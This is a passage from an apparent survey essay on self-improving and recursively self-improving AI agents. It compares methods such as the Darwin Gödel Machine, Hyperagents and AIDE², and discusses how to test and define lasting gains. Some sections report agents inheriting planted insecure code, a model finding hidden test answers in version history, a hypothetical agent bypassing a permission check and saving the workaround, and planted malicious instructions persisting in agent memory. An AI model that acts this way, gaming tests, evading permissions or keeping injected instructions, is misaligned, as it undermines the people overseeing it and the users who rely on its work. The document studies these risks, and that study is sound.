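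On held-out maths problems, 16 revisions raised the score of a model trained with the full version of ExIt by 2.0 points, compared with 1.1 for one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The original model lost 0.4 points. On most of the maths test sets, revising continued to fix more answers than it broke up to the sixteenth revision, although training had averaged fewer than two revisions.

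The results on machine-learning engineering tasks were different. The ExIt model's final score was 58.6%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but revision added slightly less to ExIt's score, 8.4 points against 9.1. ExIt's advantage was already present in the first solution, so the lasting gain from training was in solving the task rather than revising the solution.

### Learning over repeated attempts

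An agent that retries a task can also change much more of its system than Reflexion does. In *EvoTest*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had agents play the same text adventure several times in a row. The game reset after each attempt, and a second model read the transcript and proposed new versions of the agent's prompt, its settings and the routines that decided when to consult its memory. The second model also updated a record of which actions raised the score.

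The harness chooses the configuration for the next attempt based on each one's average score so far, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The previous configuration stays available in case a new one does badly. Without changing the model's weights, EvoTest performed 38% better than the strongest method that evolved only prompts, and 57% better than reinforcement learning between attempts. It won two of the games, and no other method in the comparison won any.

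He et al. call each attempt an episode, so by their definition the changes carry over between episodes. If an episode instead covers all the attempts at one task, as in the earlier discussion of Reflexion, the changes stay within a single episode. Their benchmark measures improvement in one game using only experience from that game, so a high score does not require any lesson to transfer to other games.

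Some of the saved material could still be useful elsewhere. For example, the paper's rule to examine objects before taking them might help in many adventure games, but a record that unlocking a door worked in one exact game state would not.

*META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent learns about one game from what it learns about how to learn. Gemini 3 Flash plays the game, and between attempts GPT-5 rewrites Gemini's prompt, following a "meta-prompt" that explains how to diagnose failures and what advice to give. During training, another model proposes changes to the meta-prompt based on these sessions, and the software keeps a change if it improves results across a set of validation tasks. The researchers then freeze the meta-prompt and use it on new tasks.

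Each session of attempts receives a score from 0 to 1, with later attempts counting more. On three games that were not used in training, Meta-TTL averaged 0.414 and EvoTest averaged 0.325. A version of Meta-TTL with the same models but an untrained meta-prompt scored 0.286, and this comparison is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the training. Meta-TTL's advantage varied by game, and on Zork 3 EvoTest scored almost the same. Both methods also did well on the three training games, but Meta-TTL's score there is weaker evidence because its meta-prompt was developed on those games.

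In Meta-TTL, the game restarts after every attempt, the player's prompt lasts until the agent moves to another game, and the meta-prompt carries over between games. In the earlier notation, the meta-prompt is part of the improver U, so revising it persistently changes how the agent learns. The procedure R that revises the meta-prompt stays fixed. Meta-TTL improves performance on new tasks without changing any weights, whereas Test-Time Self-Improvement trains weights but carries nothing over to new tasks.

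### Searches that keep what they find

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a frozen language model to search for programs and mathematical constructions. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, it stores earlier attempts and uses hand-designed rules to build new prompts from them. Better attempts lead to better prompts, but the model doesn't learn. The result remains useful after the search ends, even if the system has not changed.

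Later systems can start from such a result. One of the problems given to AlphaEvolve was to lower the upper bound on a constant in an autocorrelation inequality, which describes how strongly a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The best human bound was 1.50973, and two versions of AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.50530 and then 1.50317. ThetaEvolve started from AlphaEvolve's construction and reached 1.50314. TTT-Discover then reached 1.50287 from scratch.

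ThetaEvolve benefited from AlphaEvolve's solution, but that solution did not make AlphaEvolve better at searching. A new search on an unrelated problem would start with the same model and rules. The same is true of the TriMul program that TTT-Discover found. On the A100, a GPU that the search had not used for timing, the program ran about twice as fast as the best human entry, so people with that hardware benefit even if nobody keeps the adapter.

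The classification changes if the program becomes part of the system that found it. Suppose a search finds a faster way to run its own language model, and the developers install it. The retained state S now includes the new program, and later searches can make more attempts with the same compute. Each attempt would be no better than before, so an improvement could appear in a comparison at equal compute but not in one with an equal number of attempts.

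The table classifies each method as its researchers used it, treating all attempts at one task as a single episode.

| Method | What changes | Reset boundary | Who benefits later | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training, standard | Weights or an adapter | After each image or task | No later task | Within-episode correction |
| Test-time training, online | Weights | End of the stream of images | Later images in the stream | Persistent change within the stream |
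| Test-Time Self-Improvement | An adapter | After each question | No later question | Within-episode correction |
| TTRL | Weights | No reset described after training on a benchmark | Later rounds and other benchmarks | Persistent change |
| TTT-Discover | An adapter and a store of solutions | End of the search; what happens to the adapter is unstated | Users of the solution | Within-episode learning with a lasting product |
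| SCoRe and ExIt | Weights in training, answers in use | Answers reset after each problem; trained weights stay | Later problems | Persistent gain from training, temporary corrections |
| EvoTest | Prompt, memory, settings and tool routines | Game resets after each attempt; learning ends with the session | Later attempts at the same game | Within-episode correction |
| Meta-TTL | Meta-prompt in training, player's prompt in use | Player's prompt resets between games; meta-prompt stays | New games and tasks | Persistent change to the improver |
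| AlphaEvolve | Store of attempts and prompts | End of the search | Users of the result and searches that start from it | Lasting product; persistent change only if the system adopts it |

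## What shows that a later system has inherited a gain?

Suppose a coding agent saves an instruction to run the tests before it submits a patch, and its later versions score higher. A report of this could mean any of four things:

1. The agent saved the item, m, so m is part of the later system S′.
2. The later system used it, so m changes what S′ does on some task.
3. The later system does better on new tasks because of it, so J(S′) is higher than the score of the same system without m.
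4. The later system has become better at producing improvements. From the same starting system and on the same budget, its improver U′ produces better successors than U.

The first three findings together make up a heritable gain, and evidence for one does not establish the next. Pu and colleagues make similar distinctions. They hold that a claim about the improver requires a controlled comparison of the updates that the old and new improvers produce.

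### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a system that produces a long line of coding agents, each a modified copy of an earlier one. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so the DGM tests its rewrites on coding tasks instead.

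A run starts with one simple agent, a frozen language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive, a store of earlier agents.
2. A diagnosis step reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
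4. The software tests the child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The selection step favours parents with high scores and few children, but any agent in the archive can still be selected. The search can therefore continue from an agent that scored worse than its parent. In the lineage that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, scores twice dropped from parent to child before a later agent did better.

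The table gives the share of tasks solved by the first agent and by the best agent after 80 iterations. Polyglot is a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
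| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench agent running on o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The first agent did about equally well on the 50 Polyglot tasks and on the full benchmark, so the 50 tasks were no easier for it. The evolved agent gained 24 points on those 50 tasks, which had guided the search, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Still, the gains on a benchmark that played no part in the search are good evidence that the evolved code helps with new tasks. These gains measure the combined effect of the accumulated code, so they don't show which features were responsible.

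With one of those features, the agent makes several attempts at each task and a model picks the best. Each choice is a within-episode correction, but the routine that makes it is now part of the agent's code and runs on every later task.

In the DGM, the agents that solve the tasks also write the next generation, so a better coder may also be a better improver. To test this, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent wrote every modification. This version improved early and then levelled off, and the full DGM finished ahead on both benchmarks. Letting the improver change therefore helped over a whole run. The comparison doesn't show that a later agent would do better than the first at improving the same agent, because the two runs soon had different agents to modify.

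The DGM's design also relies on the assumption that an agent's coding score indicates how well it can improve itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, that work found that an agent's own score does not always match its descendants' performance.

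### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

The DGM can't change its diagnosis step, which its designers wrote for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The evaluation procedure and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

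An editable meta agent should matter most outside coding. Getting better at programming may help an agent rewrite its own code, but getting better at judging research papers probably won't. The researchers therefore had hyperagents predict whether conferences had accepted papers and design reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Over five runs, the hyperagents' median test scores were 0.710 for predicting acceptance and 0.372 for designing rewards. When the initial meta agent made all the changes, the medians were 0.0 and 0.213. A version of the DGM adapted to these tasks by hand scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the difference between it and the hyperagents was not statistically significant.

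To measure the ability to improve directly, they defined a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze a meta agent M, give it a starting task agent A and let it produce up to k new task agents. They then choose the best of these, A*, by its score on a validation set, and calculate

imp@k = J_test(A*) − J_test(A)

where J_test is the score on separate test tasks. They used k = 50 and a domain that was new to the hyperagents, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. The hyperagents came from the earlier runs on papers and robots, and the researchers transferred their two parts separately and together:

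| What came from the earlier run | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The comparison between "neither part" and "meta agent only" is direct evidence for the fourth finding. Both conditions start from the same task agent and allow the same number of iterations, but the evolved meta agent produces much better successors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng, whose sample closed in October 2026, had not accepted the transfer experiment as a test of the improver because it moved both parts at once. The 3 November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* answers that objection by reporting the parts separately.

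Some of the evolved meta agents had written code to track scores across generations and store lessons from earlier attempts. In one stored note, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths.

The figure of 0.620 probably exaggerates how much better the evolved meta agents are. The starting task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so fixing the format alone could produce a large gain. When the researchers began with a grader that already worked, 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

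The advantage also shrank in longer runs. After 200 iterations in which the meta agent could change, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents improved faster, but the experiment doesn't establish that they can ultimately perform better. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

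### Faults can be heritable too

The same questions apply to the harmful change in the contaminated-benchmark experiment mentioned earlier, in which agents passed on an insecure coding habit. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied the DGM, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

With Hyperagents, both lineages that evolved on the contaminated benchmark wrote insecure code in all 30 of their solutions to held-out tasks, while the two that evolved on a clean counterpart did so in none. The underlying model was the same, so the benchmark caused the fault. The DGM was harder to contaminate. Its diagnosis prompt asks for general improvements instead of task-specific ones, and the experiment succeeded only after the researchers changed that prompt.

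In one DGM lineage, the agent had added an insecure tool to its own code but never called it on the held-out tasks, and all 30 solutions were safe. Someone who inspected only the code would have found the inherited tool but missed that it had no effect on these tasks.

After further evolution on a clean benchmark, a contaminated DGM agent still wrote insecure code in 28 of 30 solutions, and an agent from the third system did so in all 30. The clean benchmark did not penalise insecure code, so agents that wrote it had no disadvantage in selection. Evolution on a benchmark that did penalise it reduced the DGM agent's count to eight. An item can therefore survive many generations without being useful, so its survival is not evidence of a gain.

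Review by other models didn't reliably help either. In the third system, a panel of three models reviews proposed changes, and it approved the insecure instructions. In one run, the agent flagged its instruction as a security problem and proposed a correction, but the instruction remained in the final version.

### Testing whether an inherited item helps

The most direct test is to remove the item from the later version, leave everything else unchanged and run the same tasks again. If performance stays the same, the item probably wasn't responsible for the gain. However, if two items do the same job, removing either one alone makes no difference, so researchers have to remove both.

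Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used a different method to find an inherited item that was similarly inactive. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research tasks, such as improving a program that trains a model. One rewrite added a rule to stop the agent from choosing a solution because of a lucky score. The rule was saved and it ran, but when the researchers replayed it on the agent's held-out runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

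Held-out tasks guard against another kind of luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a loop that tests 99 proposals, none better than the starting system, and accepts each one that beats the highest score so far. If the scores contain independent random noise, the loop still accepts 4.2 proposals on average, and its best score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise, although the system hasn't improved.

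AIDE²'s main run also made 99 proposals. It accepted seven and raised its score from 0.703 to 0.778, while two further runs accepted two and four. These counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. The timing of the acceptances is more informative, because lucky records become rarer as the best score rises. By the same calculation, chance alone would produce only about 1.3 acceptances from the 28th proposal onwards, and the main run had five. The final agent also outperformed the first on four benchmarks not used in selection, which is stronger evidence. It matched or exceeded a production agent that people had developed over two years.

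A held-out test loses its value if the agent can find the answers. Roesner and Kohno discovered that the coding tasks in Hyperagents and the DGM left the hidden tests and reference solutions in each project's version history, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes found them. They note that the older models in the published experiments may not have exploited this.

The test can also be unreliable if its grader makes the same errors as the judge that guided the search. In a study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same mistakes.

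Agents need to be compared on equal budgets. An evolved DGM agent that makes several attempts at each task probably uses more computation than its ancestor, which may explain part of its higher score, as with correction loops. AIDE² avoids this by giving every agent the same amount of money per task to cover the model's tokens and running its programs. Its final agent used much shorter prompts, about a fiftieth of the original length on two benchmarks, which left more of the budget for other steps.

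The search that produced the later version also used compute. To show that updating the system was worthwhile, researchers can compare the later version with the original system running a longer search on the same total compute. Matching the number of proposals doesn't necessarily match the compute, because some proposals can take much more than others.

Finally, researchers need to repeat the whole loop from the beginning. Testing one evolved agent many times measures that agent precisely, but it can't show whether another run would produce an equally good one. Gains can vary between runs. In Hyperagents, when only the task agent was transferred, the median gain over five runs was 0.100, but the confidence interval extended to 0.560. Repetition is slow, since one DGM run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

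### The swap test

None of these tests shows that a later improver is better than an earlier one. Few papers include the swap test needed to show this, in which both improvers start from the same system with the same budget and are judged by the successors they produce.

An invented example shows what can go wrong without it. A first agent solves 40 of 100 held-out tasks. The earlier improver gives it a tool for running tests, and the resulting second agent solves 44. The system then revises its improver, and the later improver produces a third agent that solves 53. The gain per round has risen from four tasks to nine, so the later improver appears to be more than twice as good. A swap test adds the two combinations that the run never tried:

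| Starting agent | Result with the earlier improver | Result with the later improver |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, 40 tasks solved | 44 | 43 |
| Second agent, 44 tasks solved | 55 | 53 |

Both improvers achieve more when they start from the second agent, because that agent can run tests and its logs record which patches fail. With either agent, though, the later improver does slightly worse than the earlier one. The final agent solves 13 more tasks than the first, but the gain would have been 15 tasks if the system had never revised its improver.

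Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove a general version of this point. If a system's state completely determines its improver, no number of ordinary runs can separate the improver's effect from the state's. Researchers can also miss a real improvement in the improver, because gains may shrink as the system approaches the highest possible score.

One positive result comes from MetaRSI, a system that revises its data, harness and model (*MetaRSI / RSI2*, 2026). Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that MetaRSI's researchers made two copies of a released system and had the original improver work on one and an updated improver on the other. On the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

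Such a result may not hold under other conditions. STOP is an earlier system in which a program for improving code rewrites itself. The rewritten program improved code better than the original did when it ran on GPT-4, but not when it ran on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test, which they call an ignition test, on AIDE². Both conditions started from the agent that the main run had reached at step 47. That agent did the rewriting in one condition, and the production agent that had driven the main run did it in the other. After three runs of 50 steps in each condition, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The step-47 agent reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the researchers consider three runs too few to conclude anything from this difference in speed. The scores also come from the selection benchmark,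 so the test would have been incomplete even with a clear winner.

A successful swap test covers only one revision of the improver. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over several revisions and find that the improver's advantage keeps growing after accounting for the total resources used.

### Is persistence enough for "recursive"?

Even the looser definitions of recursive self-improvement require more than persistence. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it as a process in which an AI system helps to modify itself, retains the changes and uses the revised system for later work and improvement. A saved note that only helps an agent with its next tasks partly meets this definition, but it doesn't contribute to later improvement.

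Srikanth and colleagues use the term for a loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. This is a weaker condition, because the rewritten agent doesn't have to do any of the editing. In AIDE²'s main run, the production agent proposed every rewrite and never changed. In the notation used earlier, S changed seven times and U stayed the same. The discovered agent did the rewriting only in the ignition test, where it produced further accepted improvements. That test satisfies the definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, whether or not the discovered agent was the better improver.

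Stricter definitions exclude the main run. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, point out that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without being recursive. They also require that the results of earlier improvements lead to a better next revision, and that the improver use its gains to improve itself.

The definition by Pu and colleagues also requires the system to revise and reuse the procedure that changes its learning rules. Promptbreeder, which evolves both its task prompts and the prompts that rewrite them, does not meet this condition because its procedure for changing the rewriting prompts stays fixed. Any such definition has to say how many levels the system must be able to revise, since every system discussed here leaves some outer procedure fixed. In Hyperagents, for example, parent selection and evaluation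 stay fixed.

The DGM meets the looser definitions because each new agent can write the next generation. Whether it meets the stricter ones is less clear, because its diagnosis step and selection rule never change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* places it between systems that evolve solutions under a fixed loop and systems that improve the modification process itself.

Hyperagents come closer to the strict definitions, and Pu and colleagues cite them as a system that revises its own improvement procedure. The experiment that transferred only the meta agent supports the first link that Luo and colleagues require, because what the meta agent had retained led to better revisions in a new domain. It can't support the second link, because the researchers froze the meta agent during the test. In the longer experiment, the meta agent could keep rewriting itself, but the inherited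 version had no statistically significant advantage over a new one.

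## Should a lasting gain be required before a method is called self-improving?

Surveys differ on this question, and they don't all define the same term. Some reserve "self-improving" or "self-evolving" for systems that keep their gains. Others also count systems that improve an answer during a single run, and several grade methods by how long their effects last. A reader who sees the label on a coding agent may therefore expect its next patch to be better, when the agent only improved the current patch before submitting it.

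### Definitions that require persistence

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets three necessary conditions for a self-evolving agent. Its changes must follow some signal of success, such as a score or a critique. They must last across sessions, so that later behaviour depends on more than the current context window. The agent must also decide when and what to change, without a person approving each step. An ordinary chatbot meets none of these conditions. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, meets the first two but not the third.

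An agent that adds every interaction to a memory store fails only the first condition, because nothing steers what it keeps. Excluding it is debatable, because the store produces a lasting gain if looking up earlier tasks helps the agent do better on later ones, even though nobody selected the store's contents. Lin and colleagues ask how a system chooses its changes, whereas the test J(S′) > J(S) depends only on the result.

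*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* defines "self-improvement" in terms of retention. The system obtains an update and commits it to the model's weights or to the harness, which turns experience into "accumulated capability gains". The survey's historical chapter is stricter. It classes Samuel's checkers program as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. STaR would also fail that standard, since its filter and training procedure never change. The survey therefore uses "self-improvement" for two requirements, one close to persistence and the other close to recursion.

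According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, a survey by Ye and colleagues distinguishes refinement of a single task, lasting self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement, which also requires a greater capacity to make further improvements.

### Definitions that include temporary gains

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* does not require a lasting gain. It covers any AI system that improves itself during deployment using feedback it receives there, whether the system changes its own state or spends more computation on sampling, search or tools. Methods of the second kind, such as self-consistency, therefore count as self-improving even though they typically leave no lasting change once the answer is finished.

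This definition depends on when a gain arrives, regardless of how long it lasts. It includes a vote even if the system keeps no record of it afterward. If a separate offline process later fine-tunes the model on the system's records of its work, the survey attributes the gain to training and excludes it from test-time intelligence, even if the gain is permanent. This suits a survey of deployment methods, but it would be an odd general definition of self-improvement.

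Chen and colleagues are more explicit about what can improve. In their definition, a system helps to produce "a better version of itself or of its own outputs", as judged by some evaluator. They distinguish types of improvement mainly by the evaluator. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external standard, whereas open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. An agent could rewrite its own code for months and still be doing bounded self-refinement if it were judged by the same tests throughout.

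*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) also seems to take the inclusive view. It describes a cycle in which a model acquires data, selects the useful part, trains on it and refines its outputs during inference, with automated evaluation throughout. The refinement stage doesn't need to change the weights. However, the paper defines self-improvement as "not a one-off refinement" and requires each round to build on outputs or experience from earlier rounds.

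By the survey's definition, a refined answer therefore counts as part of self-improvement when the cycle uses it again. PaLM's majority votes, for example, became part of such a cycle only when researchers fine-tuned the model on the winning solutions. On this reading, the survey comes closer to requiring a lasting gain than its list of stages suggests.

### Scales instead of a single threshold

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) separates changes that an agent makes during a test task from changes it makes between tasks. Its strict formal definition requires that an agent's changes come from its own experience and have a persistent effect on how it acts, and that the agent can explore or start learning on its own initiative. The survey does not enforce this definition, because the field is young and full autonomy is still an aspiration. Its scale runs from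 "proto-evolution", which includes prompting a model with feedback, to agents that diagnose and reconfigure themselves. It therefore includes Self-Refine as a way for agents to evolve, although Self-Refine keeps nothing after the task.

Gong and colleagues treat persistence as one of three dimensions, along with what the system can modify and how much of the improvement loop it runs without outside help. These dimensions can vary separately. For example, one agent may run its whole correction loop unaided and keep nothing afterward, while another keeps every change but needs a person to approve each one. They use the dimensions to distinguish local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development, in which the system modifies the procedures that produce or accept future updates.

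The most precise scale comes from Han and colleagues, who attach a minimum standard of evidence to each level:

| Level | Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Adaptation to the current task | Feedback changes the current attempt, and the reset discards the change |
| L1 | Persistent gain in capability | Later independent attempts or tasks benefit from what the system retained |
| L2 | Inherited change to the improvement process | The system revises part of its improver, and the revision governs later updates |
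| L3 | Verified gain in the improver | The revised improver produces larger gains from the same starting systems, with matched resources and independent tests |

A level describes the evidence for one system under one test protocol, so the same method can reach L1 in one paper and only L0 in another. The levels don't depend on whether the change is in weights, memory or code. They also don't measure human involvement, which Han and colleagues record separately.

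A scale like this gives more information than a label, but anyone writing a title or a product description still has to decide whether to use the word "self-improving". That depends on whether the word should apply from L0 or only from L1.

### What accumulates when a system keeps its gains

One argument for starting at L1 is that only retained gains can build on one another. Suppose each round of work improves performance by 2%, where performance is a quantity with no ceiling, such as the number of tasks an agent completes per dollar. If the system keeps every gain, its performance after n rounds is

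Jₙ = J₀ × 1.02ⁿ

A system that improves by 2% each round and keeps every gain performs about seven times as well after 100 rounds as at the start. If a reset discards the gain after each round, the system starts round 100 at its initial performance, J₀, and finishes 2% above it.

The figure of 2% is invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that it stays constant. The next table starts from a performance of 1 and varies that assumption:

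| Gain in each round | Performance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 2%, lost at each reset | 1.02 |
| 2% of the original level, retained | 3.00 |
| 2% of the current level, retained | 7.24 |
| 2% at first, then one-twentieth smaller each round, retained | 1.49 |
| 2% at first, then one-fiftieth larger each round, retained | About 405 |

Retaining gains makes growth possible but doesn't guarantee that it will be large. In the case with shrinking gains, performance levels off at about one and a half times its starting value. Wu, Li and Liu trained open models on the models' own solutions, and the results resembled this case more than the sevenfold one, because accuracy stopped rising after four or five rounds.

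The sevenfold case doesn't require a better improver either, since the same procedure could deliver 2% every time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that, in real systems too, a loop with a fixed improver can produce gains that accumulate and repeat, and that many useful systems work this way. The difference between 7.24 and 405 comes from improving the improver. The arithmetic therefore supports requiring lasting gains for "self-improving", and also an improver that becomes more effective for "recursively self-improving".

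Requiring a lasting gain doesn't imply that lasting gains are always more valuable. Voting raised PaLM's accuracy on grade-school maths by 17.9 percentage points, and few single updates to a memory or a prompt achieve as much. But the system has to repeat the computation for the vote on every question.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) offers a general way to describe this difference. It defines a system's "grasp" as the performance it can reach with each amount of work when the information it receives is held fixed. Grasp can be drawn as a curve of performance against work. Extra computation on the current task moves a system along its curve, whereas training can give it a new curve. A system with low grasp may still succeed through "grind", by doing a lot of work.

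Voting moved PaLM along its curve, while training it on its own solutions raised the whole curve, improving accuracy both with a single solution and with a vote.

Outside feedback, such as a failed test, can give an agent new information that it could not have worked out with more computation, so part of the gain comes from that information. But unless the agent stores it, the agent will have to run the test again to get it back. Sunehag therefore counts notes, tests and saved intermediate results, as well as weights, among the things that can reduce later work.

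### What happens when a system keeps a mistake

Gong and colleagues argue that persistence also matters for safety, because a saved mistake can go through selection and inheritance. In their hypothetical example, two coding agents make the same initial mistake of getting around a permission check, but only one saves the workaround as a reusable skill. If developers then train a new model on records of that agent's later work, the model may learn the same workaround.

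Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of discovering the bypass on any task. Over 100 tasks, the agent that forgets will use it once on average, while an agent that saves it and reuses it on every later task will use it about 37 times. Deleting the saved bypass afterwards may not undo the damage if another model has already trained on the results.

Lin and colleagues describe the same change in terms of attacks. A reset removes a malicious instruction planted in a static agent's context, but a self-evolving agent may write the instruction into its memory, tools or weights, where it stays after the attacker has gone. They tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework built around self-evolution, and all 40 persisted. This result shows that the harmful material survived, but not that the agent will use it. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent, for example, never called the insecure tool it had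 inherited.

A reset also undoes changes only to the system itself. Clearing an agent's context doesn't restore a customer's deleted files or make a published password secret again. A system with no memory can be dangerous in a single run, and Gong and colleagues also point out that persistent change isn't necessarily unsafe. The risk argument is about what a reviewer needs to inspect. If a system discards its changes, the reviewer can concentrate on the deployed version and its behaviour during a run, but if it keeps them, the reviewer also has to inspect the changes and the versions that inherit them, a difference that is hidden when both kinds of system share a label.

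### Improving an answer or improving a system

The simplest objection to requiring a lasting gain is linguistic. "Self-improving" could reasonably mean that a model improves its work without help, just as "self-taught" describes how someone learned. A model that improves its own draft would fit that meaning. Chen and colleagues allow for this meaning by including outputs in their definition.

The word "self" has no settled meaning in this literature. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) deliberately gives the word a minimal meaning, only that the process refers back to itself, and says "recursive auto-improvement" would do equally well. Neither the word's ordinary meaning nor its technical history rules out the inclusive reading.

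The objection is weaker when the label describes a model or an agent, because a reader can fairly expect a "self-improving agent" to be better afterwards. Acikgoz and colleagues titled their paper *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, although their method restores the original weights before the next question. "Self-correction" and "self-refinement" already describe the improvement of an answer without suggesting anything about the next task. Researchers could therefore reserve "self-improving" for systems without having to invent a new term.

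### Episodes that last for days

A second objection concerns long runs. Sunehag cites a run that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that the three-dimensional equations can develop a singularity (a point where the solution breaks down) in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent.

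If the whole run is one episode, nothing the agents learned during it counts as persistent, even if it helped agents that worked later in the run. Yet their notes would count if the organisers had divided the same work into 100 shorter runs and kept the files. It seems arbitrary for the label to depend on where one run ends and the next begins.

Persistence depends on whether a gain survives a reset, not on how much time has passed. A long run can contain more than one reset boundary. An agent may lose its context when it finishes an assignment, and the organisers may later shut down the whole system. If an agent stores a useful method and other agents with fresh contexts then solve later parts of the problem with less work, the group has a gain that persists across assignments. The gain persists across runs only if the stored material is still there when the next problem arrives. A paper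 can claim a gain across assignments without claiming one across runs, provided it names the boundary.

The proof is a lasting result in either case. A paper posted the next day used a language model to inspect the proof's machine-checked version and build on the theorem to prove a further result. Other researchers benefited, but the agents that found the proof would be better at their next problem only if they could use the proof or something they had learned while producing it.

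The objection does succeed against the stronger view that gains within an episode are minor or superficial, because a system can do very important work and keep nothing from it. Calling its method "within-episode correction" describes only what carries over to later episodes, not how valuable the result is.

### Choosing a boundary to suit the claim

Whether a gain counts as lasting can depend on how researchers define a session. Lin and colleagues list Reflexion among the systems whose changes persist across sessions, but in the original Reflexion program, reflections carry over only between attempts at the same task. The classification is therefore correct if each retry counts as a new session, but not if a new session means a new task.

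A company's incentives can influence where it says an episode ends. If it wants to advertise a self-improving product, it can place a reset after every attempt, so that a note used on the second attempt appears to survive a reset. It can also describe a year of deployment as one long episode to avoid special rules for self-modifying systems.

A similar choice concerns what belongs to the system. Sunehag considers a language model inside a control program that builds its prompts and checks its answers. A prompt that the program writes is the system's own work if the system includes the program, but an outside input if the system is the model alone. When a coding agent saves a note and reloads it the next day, the agent as a whole has changed, but the model inside it has not.

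Han and colleagues respond by requiring researchers to declare the boundary across which they measure persistence. Sunehag similarly keeps the system's own boundary fixed throughout a comparison. Neither rule prevents a self-serving choice of boundary, but both let readers see the choice and reject it.

Matching the boundary to the claim also helps. For a coding assistant, the natural test is a new task in a new session, because customers would expect to see an improvement there. When a method counts as self-improving under one boundary but not another, a paper can report both results. Reflexion, for example, would report a gain over repeated attempts at a task and no mechanism for carrying that gain to the next task.

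This problem affects any claim that a system has improved, not only claims about persistence, because the result depends on which tasks the researchers used and how much computation they allowed. The usual remedy is to state those choices. Researchers still measure accuracy, for example, even though someone can pick an easy test.

### When a temporary correction improves the successor

The most difficult objection to requiring a lasting gain comes from AI research. An agent might repair a script for training language models. Its first version crashes, the agent reads the error message, and its third version works. The agent forgets everything when the session ends, so under the persistence requirement this was a within-episode correction. But the repaired script stays in the company's code, the company trains its next model with it, and that model may be a better researcher. A definition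 based only on the first agent's memory would exclude any such improvement.

AI systems already help develop later models. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. Sunehag describes a less direct route. GitHub, which hosts software projects, recorded 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. People and agents increasingly produce this code together, and developers use some of it to train later models.

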